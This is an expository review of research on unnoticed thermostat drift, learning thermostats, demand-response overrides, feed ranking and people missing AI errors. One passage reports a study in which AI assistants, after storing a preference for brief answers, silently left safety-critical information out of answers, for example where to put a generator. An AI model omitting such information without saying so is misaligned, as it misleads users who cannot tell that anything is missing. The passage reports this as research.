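Engineers were studying imperceptible temperature changes long before thermostats had software, because letting a building's temperature drift a little through the day reduces the need for heating and cooling. *Literature Review on Thermal Comfort in Transient Conditions* (Hensen, 1990) found good evidence that people experience a drift slower than 0.5°C an hour as if the temperature were steady. *Occupant acceptability of eight-hour-long temperature ramps in the summer* (Berglund and Gonzalez, 1978) calls that rate "almost undetectable".

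The results conflict when the temperature changes faster. At rates between 0.5 and 1.5°C an hour, one team found that the speed made no difference to how far the temperature could drift before people objected. Another found that people accepted a larger drift when the temperature changed faster. Hensen suspects the results differ because the teams asked different questions. The second team asked people directly whether the conditions were acceptable, which produces a wider acceptable range than inferring it from their comfort ratings.

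Speed matters because the temperature sensors in human skin respond to the rate of change as well as to the temperature itself. *Thermal illusions for thermal displays*, a review, cites experiments in which people failed to notice their skin warming by 5 or 6°C at half a degree a minute, but could feel a small rise at a tenth of a degree a second. (This was skin under a heat source. Room air acts on it much less directly.)

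A shift of 1.1°C spread evenly over three weeks is about 0.05°C a day, more than 200 times slower than Hensen's threshold. Some people in Oregon noticed anyway. The threshold only implies that a slow drift feels like a steady temperature, and a steady temperature can be too cold. With a slow drift, people don't feel a sudden change, but the range in which they are comfortable is no wider.

In *Human thermal comfort under dynamic conditions*, Favero, Sartori and Carlucci (2021) put 38 people in an office-like chamber at about 22°C and, without telling them that the temperature would change, steadily warmed or cooled the room at up to 4.4°C an hour. Participants did their ordinary work and pressed a button once they were uncomfortable enough to want to do something about it.

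Of the 314 runs, 223 ended with someone uncomfortable because of the temperature. So did 36 of the 46 runs with the slowest cooling, at most 1.4°C an hour, so slower changes postponed discomfort but didn't reliably prevent it. Discomfort from warmth depended mainly on how warm the room had become, whereas discomfort from cold depended mainly on how far the temperature had fallen from where it started. During cooling, 83% of the discomfort events occurred within the limits of the main American comfort standard, compared with 30% during warming. This is a concern for Seasonal Savings, because its worthwhile savings come from turning the heating down. But these rooms cooled within hours, and Seasonal Savings takes weeks, which gives people time to adapt or put on a jumper.

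People are good at detecting small temperature differences when they can compare them directly. Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation on humans' sensitivity to environmental temperature*, had 26 people walk between chambers kept at 23 to 25°C and say whether each was warmer or colder than the one before. They were right 75% of the time when the difference was 0.38°C, and 95% of the time when it was 0.92°C. So most people could detect the full effect of Seasonal Savings if they could compare this week's room temperature directly with last month's, but the gradual schedule prevents that comparison.

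People can also be affected by a change they don't notice. Someone who is asleep, for example, cannot notice a new setpoint but may still sleep worse. *Effects of Heatwaves and Tropical Nights on Sleep* describes a year-long study of 50 older adults around Boston, who slept best in bedrooms between 20 and 25°C and less efficiently above that. In *Time-varying associations of temperature and sleep as a marker of heat adaptation*, a study of 13 outdoor workers in Spain, each extra degree indoors was associated with about three minutes less sleep a night.

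These are correlations from small groups, and they concern warmth, so they apply to turning down the air conditioning, not the heating. Google seems alert to the problem, since on older thermostats the summer version makes its subtlest changes at night. Lee, Berning and colleagues (2025) write in *Home-Based Monitoring of Sleep and Bedroom Temperature in Older Adults* that laboratory experiments have established that temperature affects sleep, but that it isn't clear how far this holds in older people's own bedrooms. They have begun to vary bedroom temperatures through connected thermostats to find out. Asking the sleepers wouldn't settle it, because perceived and measured sleep can differ, as *Under the Covers* notes in its study of a temperature-controlled mattress cover.

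### Knowing that a feed has an order

Readers of a feed see only one version of it, and many haven't known that there was another. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published a study of 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom didn't know that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. The researchers built a tool that showed participants the filtered feed beside the unfiltered one, a comparison Facebook didn't offer.

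Later surveys found less ignorance of that kind, but much uncertainty. In 2018, 53% of American adults on Facebook told the Pew Research Center that they didn't understand why the site included some posts in their feed and not others. In a Norwegian survey that Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher analysed a few years later, about six in ten people rated their own awareness of algorithms as low or non-existent. The three figures measure different things and don't form a trend. They also predate the feeds of 2026, in which recommended posts from strangers have made it more obvious that software selects what people see.

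None of this measures a noticing rate in the sense used for the thermostat. Someone may know that software orders their feed and still have no way of telling that it started placing a cousin's posts lower on Tuesday. General awareness is closer to a precondition for noticing what the system does. People who don't know about the ranking can notice that the cousin seems to be posting less, but they will look for the reason elsewhere.

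### Looking straight at it and missing it

Unlike a householder, a programmer who reviews an AI agent's code knows that the agent has acted, can see the result on the screen and has the job of checking it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how much these advantages help. Each of 36 programmers used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained an error that the checks didn't catch, and the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

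In one of these tasks, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have revealed it.

Of 71 usable attempts at tasks with a hidden error, 43 ended with the error still in the code. In 34 of those 43 (79%), the programmer rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers did more checking than was required in 65 of the 71 attempts, but in 23 it was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 attempts the programmer produced evidence that could have exposed the error, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

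After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually done. They then caught 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed (from 4.17 to 4.09), so being sure that nothing is wrong seems to be a very poor indicator of whether there is an error.

An obvious failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden error came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Across all sequences, people did about equally well before and after a visible failure. The evidence that attention fades is therefore only suggestive, though it fits earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which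 people described checking less once the AI had been doing a good job.

In those tasks, the code at least contained evidence of the mistake, but a reader has no such evidence when an assistant leaves something out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, studied what happens when an AI assistant applies a remembered preference to later, unrelated questions. The test used 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator during a power cut, each with two or three pieces of information that the user needed to decide safely or well. Two AI judges checked whether each of five models had included this information, and an item counted as missing only if both judges agreed that it was.

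With neutral memories, between 4% and 16% of answers lacked at least one critical item. When Cahyono added one line recording that the user preferred short, simple answers, the share rose for every model, most for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (from 16% to 64%) and least for GPT-6 Luna (from 4% to 12%). Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who asked for brevity presumably did not mean to give up safety warnings, and would have had no way to find out that the assistant had interpreted the request that way.

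Cahyono also let the models infer a trait. In a chat about something unrelated, such as tidying a garage, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually recorded this as a general fact about the person. Four of the five models left critical items out of later answers more often than they did with neutral memories, by 5 to 14 percentage points, and they did not mention 75% to 94% of these omissions. The evidence is weaker here, because having an earlier chat at all explained part of the increase. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear difference when compared with the same chat without the remark.

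Such gaps are fairly easy to make noticeable. In a version where the user also asked for a simple answer, Cahyono instructed the models to keep critical information and to state when they left details out. Unmentioned omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers. But Gemini still dropped a critical item in 58% of its answers, compared with 68% without the instruction. Users would have known something was missing, but would have had to ask for it.

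### Harmless, or impossible to trace

If all that matters about a room is how it feels, a drop in temperature that nobody feels harms nobody, and it saves gas. More than 80% of the Oregon respondents who recalled joining gave lower bills as a reason. A household that gets the lower bill and never notices the cooler nights has received what it asked for, and a daily alert about each fraction of a degree would only have caused worry. The omissions may also be less serious than they look. When Cahyono had an AI model play the user and make a plan from each answer, between 20% and 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed under every kind of memory, apparently because a capable reader fills the gaps from its own knowledge. No human readers took part, so the test doesn't show whether people would do as well.

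This defence holds only if how people feel is the only thing at stake. It doesn't cover a person who sleeps slightly less in a warmer bedroom and blames coffee, or one who never learns that a generator can poison the people in a house. The defence is also hard to check by asking people. The Oregon evaluators grouped respondents who had noticed nothing with those who felt equally comfortable, so their comfort figures could not have revealed whether anyone was colder without knowing why.

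Most of the Facebook users in Eslami's study were about as satisfied with their feeds months later as they had been before they knew about the algorithm, which suggests that the filtering itself hadn't bothered them much. But before the study, many had assumed they were missing posts because their friends had chosen to leave them out. This belief harmed them, and Facebook could not have learned of the harm from complaints, because the users blamed their friends.

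## How thermostats learn comfort from manual overrides

Someone in a cold room can usually turn the heating up, so a thermostat gets more direct feedback than a social media feed that ranks a cousin's posts too low. A learning thermostat uses these overrides to estimate which temperatures a household finds comfortable. But many hours pass between overrides, and the estimate depends heavily on how the software treats those hours.

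### The learning loop

A learning thermostat measures the indoor temperature and uses motion sensors or a phone's location to detect whether anyone is home. It then runs the heating or cooling to reach the setpoint scheduled for that hour. If somebody overrides the setpoint, the software records the new temperature and the time, and revises its estimate of what is comfortable at that hour. It uses the revised estimate as the setpoint the next time that hour comes around.

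The simplest way to revise the estimate is to move it part of the way towards the temperature the person chose:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (chosen temperature − old estimate)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. If the old estimate is 68°F, the person chooses 72°F and w is 0.25, the new estimate is 69°F. If w is large, a single override during a fever can change the schedule substantially, but if w is small, people have to repeat their overrides before the thermostat adjusts. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, tested a cautious design in British homes. Their software treated each press of the "+" button as noisy evidence of what the user wanted, so the setpoint might not move until the user had pressed several times. One participant needed four presses to change the setpoint by half a degree and concluded that the thermostat was counting in tenths of a degree.

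The software also has to learn when people are home and how the building responds to heating. A Nest thermostat learns both, according to the Behavioural Insights Team (2017). Errors in either can distort the estimate of comfort. If the motion sensor misses somebody reading on the sofa, the thermostat may treat the house as empty and ignore an hour of discomfort. If the house warms up slowly, a person may override a setpoint before the room reaches it, even though that temperature would have suited them.

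### Two ways to treat an hour without an override

If a family spends an hour at 66°F and nobody touches the thermostat, a system can label that hour "comfortable". Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, do this in a controller that decides every 15 minutes whether to run the heating or cooling. The controller tries to minimise a weighted sum of electricity cost and a discomfort penalty. An override raises the penalty, by more if there were other overrides in the previous four hours. Each 15-minute period in which someone is home and nobody intervenes earns a small reward. Periods when the house is empty add neither a discomfort penalty nor a reward.

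The reward discourages needless changes by the controller, and it is reasonable in the simulation Liang and colleagues used to test it. Their simulated occupant prefers 22°C. When the room is the wrong temperature and the controller isn't correcting it, the occupant overrides with a probability that grows with the square of the error, up to a cap. If the cap doesn't apply, an error of 2°F (1.1°C) gives a 14% chance of an override every 15 minutes. At that rate, the occupant would go four hours without an override only about 9% of the time, so four hours without one would be good evidence of comfort. Real people, however, may take much longer to act.

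The alternative is to treat the silent hour as a censored observation, a term from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event occurs. In a medical trial, the survival time of a patient who is still alive when the study ends is censored, because researchers know only that the patient lived past that point. Similarly, an hour without an override shows only that any discomfort had not led to action by the end of the hour.

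The simplest survival model assumes that, at a given temperature, a household overrides at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The probability of no override in t hours is then e^(−λt). To estimate λ, the software picks the value that makes the whole record most probable. Each override after t hours contributes a factor of λe^(−λt), and each stretch of t hours that ends without one contributes e^(−λt). The resulting estimate is the number of overrides divided by the total hours people spent at that temperature. This total includes the hours without an override, which the software uses without labeling them.

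The two treatments can lead to different decisions. In this invented record, a household has spent 100 occupied hours at each of two temperatures.

| Setpoint | Overrides in 100 hours | Hours labelled "comfortable" | Estimated override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68°F | 1 | 99% | 0.01 an hour |
| 66°F | 10 | 90% | 0.10 an hour |

A thermostat that labels hours without an override as comfortable would rate 66°F nearly as comfortable as 68°F, and might then choose 66°F to save energy. With the survival model, it would estimate that the household overrides 66°F ten times as often as 68°F. The family may well have been cold for all 100 hours at 66°F.

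If people in an uncomfortable home override the thermostat at a rate of 0.1 times an hour, the probability that they go four hours without an override is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. If people in comfortable homes never override it, four hours without an override are 1/0.67, or about 1.5, times as likely in a comfortable home as in an uncomfortable one. Those four hours would then raise the probability that a home is comfortable from 80% to 86%, but the label treats the home as certainly comfortable.

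Simulations can use a similar approach. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for groups of buildings, includes occupants modelled on real thermostat records. For each type of household, it estimates the probability of an override in a single time step from the indoor temperature T:

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bT)))

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, with separate models for raising and lowering the setpoint. The fit also includes steps without an override, which show how seldom people act at a given temperature.

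Survival models assume that when a stretch without overrides is cut short, the reason has nothing to do with discomfort. This assumption fails if people go out because the house is cold, since the record then ends just when an override was becoming likely. Several of the participants Alan and colleagues interviewed put on a jumper or wrapped themselves in a blanket when energy was expensive, and some lit a wood-burning stove. These remedies lower the override rate without improving the setpoint. The model still can't distinguish comfortable people from those who would never override.

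### How long people take to act

Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, measured how quickly overrides follow a change of setpoint. Their data came from 27,764 thermostats whose owners had agreed to share their records with researchers through a programme run by the manufacturer, ecobee. They concentrated on about 1,400 homes with a single occupant, and kept only overrides that came within two hours of the previous setpoint change, with somebody apparently at home throughout. (Motion sensors detect only about a third of the time people are present, so the researchers filled in gaps of up to 30 minutes.)

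In the full dataset, the median override of 2°F came after about 30 minutes, and the median override of 8°F after 15 to 20. Kane and Sharma infer that half of occupants will correct a setpoint that leaves them 2°F too warm or too cold within about half an hour. The data support this claim only for occupants who made an override, because they leave out everyone who was uncomfortable and did nothing. If uncomfortable people overrode at a constant rate of 0.1 an hour, half of them would still not have acted after nearly seven hours, but the median delay among those who acted in the first two hours would be 57 minutes. A study restricted to prompt overrides would therefore underestimate how long uncomfortable people usually wait.

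The size of an override is also a doubtful measure of discomfort. Few houses warm or cool by 8°F in a quarter of an hour, so a person who asks for an 8°F change at that point is unlikely to be 8°F away from comfort. Some people believe that a more extreme setting will heat the room faster. About 20% of users made more than one further change after an initial override, which Kane and Sharma take as a sign of this belief. More than half of all overrides replaced a temperature the user had chosen rather than one the automation had set.

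Not every override is a sign of discomfort. In single-occupant homes, 24% of overrides came within 10 minutes of the previous change. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people saw or heard the thermostat change, or knew the schedule and expected it. Around 40% of overrides reduced energy use, for example by turning the heating down. Some of the people who made these changes were presumably too warm, but others may have been going to bed.

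### Discomfort that builds up

A constant override rate implies that somebody who has been cold for three hours is no more likely to act in the next minute than somebody who has been cold for one. Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, a doctoral dissertation at Northeastern University, proposes instead that discomfort accumulates until the person acts. Sharma calls this thermal frustration. For a room that is too warm, the formula is:

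F(now) = [α × F(one step ago) + β × (room temperature − comfortable temperature)] × motion

F is the level of frustration, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past discomfort keeps. The weight on current discomfort is β, which Sharma fixes at 1. Motion is 1 if the sensors detect someone and 0 otherwise, so frustration falls to zero when the room seems empty. The person overrides the thermostat when F passes a personal threshold.

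For example, suppose α is 0.9, the threshold is 15 and each step lasts five minutes. In a room that is 8°F too warm, F rises from 8 to 15.2 in the second step, and the person overrides the thermostat after 10 minutes. If the room is 2°F too warm, the person overrides after 70 minutes. At 1°F, F levels off at 10 and never reaches the threshold, so the person is uncomfortable all day but never overrides. If this theory is right, the lack of an override in the first hour is no evidence against a discomfort of 2°F, and the lack of an override over any length of time is no evidence against a discomfort of 1°F.

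Sharma tested the theory against two simpler theories on 634 thermostats, fitting each one separately to every home. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing.

| Theory | When the person overrides | Score with all overrides | Score without routine overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | A fixed time after the last setpoint change | 0.077 | 0.098 |
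| Comfort zone | As soon as the temperature leaves a fixed range | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| Thermal frustration | When accumulated discomfort passes a threshold | 0.064 | 0.096 |

All three theories predicted poorly. On Sharma's preferred measure, the area under the curve, thermal frustration scored slightly higher than the comfort zone (49.4 against 47.1) once routine overrides were excluded, but guessing scores 50 on the usual version of that measure. Sharma concedes that the results don't establish thermal frustration as the better theory. The test was also harsh because it scored every five-minute interval separately, so a model that predicted an override ten minutes too early made two errors, a false alarm and a miss.

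The last column of the table points to a problem for any thermostat that learns from overrides. Many people change the setting at the same time each day, such as when they get up or go to bed, whatever the temperature. Sharma calculated how often people in each home changed the setting at each time of day, then removed overrides that were more likely to be routine than a response to discomfort. All three scores then rose by 24% to 51%, though from a very low base.

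A thermostat should learn from a routine override, because someone who turns the heating down at eleven every night would probably like the schedule to do it. But it shouldn't take the change as evidence that the room was too warm at half past ten.

### Settings that outlast the wish behind them

An override can also remain in force after the person has stopped wanting it. On an ecobee thermostat, a manual change, or "hold", may last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change, or indefinitely. In *The Impact of Climate Change* (*Management Science*, 2026), Blair, Alizamir and Wang used ecobee records to study how households respond to the weather. Households that often overrode their schedules stayed at the new setpoint for long periods and later returned only partway to the scheduled one.

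In Gill and Arcilla (2026), *How ecobee's Voluntary Donate Your Data Program is Playing a Role*, an interview on the manufacturer's website, Blair describes somebody who comes in on a hot day, sets the air conditioning very low because they mistakenly believe the house will cool faster, and forgets to change it back. Suppose the thermostat holds that setting for 20 hours. If it labels silent hours "comfortable", it would record one request for 68°F followed by 20 hours of apparent satisfaction, although the person wanted 68°F for perhaps one of them. An override is most informative when somebody makes it, and the hours that follow are no more informative than any other period without feedback.

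The researchers attribute long holds to forgetting, but thermostat records alone can't confirm this. The records show how long a setting lasted, but a household might keep a hold for a week because it prefers the new temperature. Alizamir suggests either reminding people that a hold is still on or returning to the schedule automatically after a certain time, according to UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches. A reminder would also help with learning, because if most people cancelled the hold when reminded of it, they had probably forgotten it.

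The study found a related pattern in "auto" mode, in which the thermostat chooses between heating and cooling. Households that chose the mode themselves tended to switch the system off in spring and autumn. Households on auto left it running, and it alternated between heating and cooling. The energy use of households on auto also responded less to the weather. People who pick auto may differ from those who don't, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. But a thermostat in auto mode could heat a house through a mild April without an override, though the household might have been just as happy with the heating off.

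People's preferred indoor temperatures also adapt to the temperature outside, according to *Energy Consumption and Habit Formation* (Ge and Ho, 2017), a study of more than 60,000 thermostats. An override from January may therefore be a poor guide to what the person wants in April, even if it was right at the time. This is a reason to give recent overrides more weight.

### One dial and several people

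When several people share a thermostat, its record of overrides reflects both their preferences and how readily each of them adjusts it. Suppose Ann is comfortable at 70°F and Ben at 66°F. When uncomfortable, Ben overrides 0.2 times an hour and Ann 0.02 times, perhaps because only Ben has the app on his phone. The chance of four hours without an override is e^(−0.8), or 45%, at 70°F and e^(−0.08), or 92%, at 66°F. The thermostat will estimate that the household prefers 66°F, although the difference reflects only Ben's greater tendency to override when uncomfortable.

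If Ann keeps quiet to avoid an argument, her rate falls further and the estimate becomes more lopsided. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe comfort at home as partly a matter of norms, empathy and negotiation among residents. They list the conflict between personalisation and negotiation as one of the field's four main tensions. A setpoint may be a compromise that matches nobody's preference, and a thermostat that adjusts it towards one person's comfort would undo the agreement.

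Kane and Sharma compared single-occupant homes with their whole dataset and found almost the same delays before an override (28 minutes versus 30 for a 2°F change in the heating season). They conclude that social factors have little effect on how people use thermostats. But similar delays could also occur if one person makes all the changes in a shared home, and the records don't show who changed the setting. The whole dataset also includes the single-occupant homes and homes for which the number of occupants was never reported.

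*Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments* (Suman, Rivest and Etemad, 2021) describes software that tries to infer who is home from the settings. For each known occupant and activity, the software stores an average preferred temperature and humidity, and how much each varies. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which occupant best fits the current settings, and creates a new profile if nobody fits. The method identified up to five simulated people with high accuracy. However, it assumes that only one person is home at a time, so it does not address Ann and Ben's problem. It also learns each profile from moments when the occupant isn't adjusting anything, so it treats the lack of an adjustment as a direct sample of what that person likes.

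No single temperature would suit everyone, even with perfect information about their comfort. In *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025), several real occupants reported how warm or cold they felt under different control methods, and no method satisfied more than 70% of them on average.

### Real households and simulated ones

The trial by Alan and colleagues is one of the few to test preference learning in people's homes. Thirty British households used one of three thermostats for four weeks in February and March 2015, while the price of energy changed every half hour. Each household had a £100 heating budget and could keep whatever it didn't spend. One thermostat had only manual controls, and the other two learned how much warmth the household wanted at each price. The "direct" version switched immediately to the learned temperature, while the "indirect"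 version kept the user's chosen temperature for an hour before switching.

Users gave the thermostats little to learn from. Users of the direct version changed the setpoint on its main screen about 13 times on average during the trial, and users of the indirect version about 18 times. All the thermostats had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour. Users of the two learning versions pressed it about 7 and 14 times, but the designers excluded these presses from learning so that people could make exceptions. This kept one-off events from skewing the model, but also discarded some of the clearest evidence that people were cold.

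Some participants thought their overrides were teaching the thermostat which temperatures they liked at particular times of day, when it was learning only from prices. One woman came home to an overheated house and worked out that the software must have learned she liked it warm when energy was cheap. The team found no significant differences between the three designs in the temperatures people chose or in their savings, but it could easily have missed one because each design had only ten households and their lifestyles were very different. The same five researchers also published *Save Money or Feel Cozy?* (2017), a field experiment on a thermostat that learns heating preferences.

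In a much larger trial of smart thermostats that people program themselves, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues randomly offered free thermostats to some Californian households and found little evidence that they saved energy over 18 months (*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, 2022). According to an earlier draft, *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (2021), users often overrode their schedules, usually with settings that used more energy. The thermostat offered to make a temporary change permanent only when the change saved energy. A schedule built this way would drift towards lower bills even if people's overrides were evenly balanced between warmer and cooler.

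Designers sometimes discard overrides too. *An IoT Framework for Building Energy Optimization Using Machine Learning-based MPC* (2024) collected about 1.1 temperature requests a day in total from 21 rooms and three laboratories at a university. It calls unusually high or low requests "emotional feedback" and proposes ignoring them. But even an exaggerated request shows that somebody is uncomfortable, and the system receives too few requests to ignore it.

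Many recent controllers have not been tested on real overrides. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) simulates occupants with two formulas, one based only on energy cost and the other only on a standard discomfort index. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) uses data from wearable sensors, but its dataset contains no indoor air temperatures, setpoints or heating records, so it compares control strategies without heating or cooling a room. Such tests can show that an algorithm finds a preference written into the simulation, but not how often a real person with that preference would reveal it.

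Researchers have also tested controllers in real homes, though mostly to see how well they control the heating, not how well they learn preferences. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let two kinds of software adjust the thermostat of a house with a heat pump. They estimate that the reinforcement learning software, which improves by trial and error, would take about a third less engineering effort to set up in another house.

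In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a controller trained entirely in simulation ran the heating in a Madrid home from 24 March to 5 April 2026. The occupants set a comfortable temperature range for each part of the home and could change it at any time. The controller kept the rooms within those ranges with few exceptions, and the occupants left the ranges unchanged for most of the trial. They may have been comfortable, or they may have had little reason to think about the heating during two weeks of sunny spring weather.

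## How grid programmes learn what households will tolerate

In a demand response event, a utility raises the thermostat setpoint in thousands of homes at the same hour of a hot afternoon, and it can then count how many people turn it back down. This is closer to an experiment than anything a thermostat does on its own. Operators use the count to estimate how much heat their customers will tolerate. However, they most need to know how much load will come off the grid, and a household can deliver a large reduction while being very uncomfortable.

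### From the forecast to the rebound

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, lists events that can upset this balance, such as a power plant breakdown or a heat wave that increases air conditioning use. An operator that forecasts a shortage can start expensive plants that stand idle for most of the year. In an emergency, it may have to cut off one area after another in rolling blackouts. Demand response reduces the need for both measures.

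*Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the rest of the sequence at the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a Californian public utility with over 30,000 customers in its thermostat programme. After cooling the houses in advance, the thermostats raise the setpoint, and most of the air conditioners stop. Once the rooms warm to the new setpoint, the air conditioners start again but use less electricity than they would have at the old one. Some people get too hot and turn the setpoint back down, which makes their air conditioners work harder than normal until the house has cooled. After the event, the remaining houses cool down too, and the load rises above its usual level.

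The saving therefore shrinks as the event goes on. In SMUD's ordinary four-hour events in 2024, the average home used 1.32 kW less than expected in the best hour and only 0.34 kW less in the worst.

"Less than expected" requires an estimate of what the home would have used without the event. The evaluators matched each participant with a similar non-participant and calculated:

reduction = (t₀ − t₁) − (c₀ − c₁)

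Here t₀ and t₁ are the participant's loads on comparable ordinary days and during the event, and c₀ and c₁ are the match's loads over the same periods. Suppose the participant's load falls from 2.8 to 2.3 kW, while the match's rises from 2.8 to 3.0 kW because the event day is hotter. The reduction is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 kW. Without the match, the evaluators would have estimated only 0.5 kW.

### Reliable load and comfortable people

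SMUD wants its programme to count towards resource adequacy, the requirement that a utility line up enough capacity for the peak. The credit depends on the worst hour of a four-hour event. SMUD therefore began staggering some events, so that some homes raise their setpoints at the start and others join later. In the four-hour events of 2024, this lifted the worst hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kW per home but cut the average from 0.70 to 0.54 kW. By the rule, the second pattern is better, even though it saves less electricity. (Liddell and colleagues point out that the rule and the planning software create this need for a flat reduction, not the grid itself.)

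For one event in 2025, SMUD used customers' records to decide how long each would take part. It put homes that had saved energy in the first two hours of an earlier event, but not in the third, into a two-hour group. Homes that had saved in every hour stayed eligible for the full event. The result was disappointing because the reduction in the worst hour was 0.50 kW with or without staggering, although the two sets of customers may not have been alike.

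A household's record of energy savings reflects both what its occupants tolerate and how well the building keeps out heat. A home may stop saving in the third hour because somebody overrode the setpoint or because its thin walls let the heat in. A well-insulated house with a miserable occupant who never touches the thermostat would qualify for the longest events. The operator has little reason to separate these cases, because discomfort reduces the load it can control only when a household overrides the setpoint or leaves the programme.

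Only about 4% of the devices enrolled in AC Rewards, Xcel Energy's thermostat programme in Colorado, dropped out per year, according to an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse in Xcel's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). Xcel began recording reasons for leaving in 2020, and most of the roughly 300 it recorded that year were uninformative. Ten cited discomfort during events. Other utilities told Guidehouse that they lose participants who move house, so a departure may have nothing to do with the heat.

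### Why the override rates disagree

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran et al., 2021) used records from 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) found a much higher rate, 35%, in records that ecobee owners had donated.

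In a 2025 talk, *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, Kaspar reports an override rate of about 21% for winter events in Quebec. That figure comes from a simulation of ten buildings based on data from 701 households, so it reflects how modelled occupants behave and isn't an independent count. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites an industry figure of up to 30% of households.

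| Source | Evidence | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | 6,389 thermostats, summer 2019 | 12.9% |
| Xcel Energy | Survey answers after three events in Colorado, 2020 | 20% |
| Kaspar | Simulated winter events, Quebec | About 21% |
| *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* | Industry figure for households in direct-control programmes | Up to 30% |
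| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Donated ecobee records | 35% |

Some of the spread arises because some studies count the share of events overridden and others count the share of households that override, and the two can differ widely. If every household had an independent 12.9% chance of overriding each event, about 87% of households would override at least once in a summer of 15 events. If instead 12.9% of households overrode every event and the rest never did, only 12.9% would override at least once. The first pattern would suggest that almost every household occasionally finds an event intolerable, and the second that a minority find the whole programme intolerable.

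Events also differ in severity. According to *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response*, utilities may raise cooling setpoints by 2 to 6°F for hours, regardless of what occupants find comfortable. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* used records from 403 ecobee thermostats in Southern California Edison's 2019 programme and found that overrides halved the savings in cooling load overall, with greater losses in longer events. Sarran and colleagues found a far smaller loss, roughly in line with the override rate in their study.

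In that analysis, losing half the savings reduced the programme's reliability value by only 10%, presumably because reliability depends on the few hours when the grid is short of power. But a programme's design can change this considerably. *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023), the later version of the work, compares alternative designs for California.

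Advance notice could lower or raise the override rate. It gives people time to close the blinds or arrange to be out, but it also tells them there is something to override. Notice also lets people cheat. Kane and Sharma mention households that turn up the heating before a winter event, so that when the utility lowers the setpoint by three degrees, the house ends up at the temperature they wanted. The log shows no override, and the grid gets little or no saving.

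Financial incentives can make people override less often without making them more comfortable. In the Rush Hour Rewards agreement for British Columbia, Google warns that customers who override an event may lose the reward. SMUD offers some customers a tariff that adds $0.50 per kWh during events and takes off $0.02 at most other times in summer. During an event, an air conditioner that draws 3 kW would cost an extra $1.50 for each hour it ran. Customers on this tariff reduced their load by about a third more than the others, and by about twice as much in the fourth hour. Liddell and colleagues suggest fewer overrides as one explanation, but better-insulated homes would have the same effect, and SMUD had mostly recruited people whose summer afternoon use was already low. If the price did keep people from overriding, they may still have minded the heat but preferred it to a higher bill.

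### People who rarely touch the thermostat

Sarran and colleagues also used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data into groups with different override rates, to look for what predicts an override. They name four influential factors: how often the occupants habitually change their setpoint, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and previous experience with demand response.

Two other studies support this. The 2023 ecobee study could use people's general behaviour and preferences to distinguish those who rarely override events from those who often do, without any record of how they had reacted to earlier events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) analysis of about 5,000 American households, found that a history of overriding was a critical predictor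 of what people did in later events. Indoor and outdoor temperature also mattered, as did the type of house, with households in semi-detached homes generally overriding the most.

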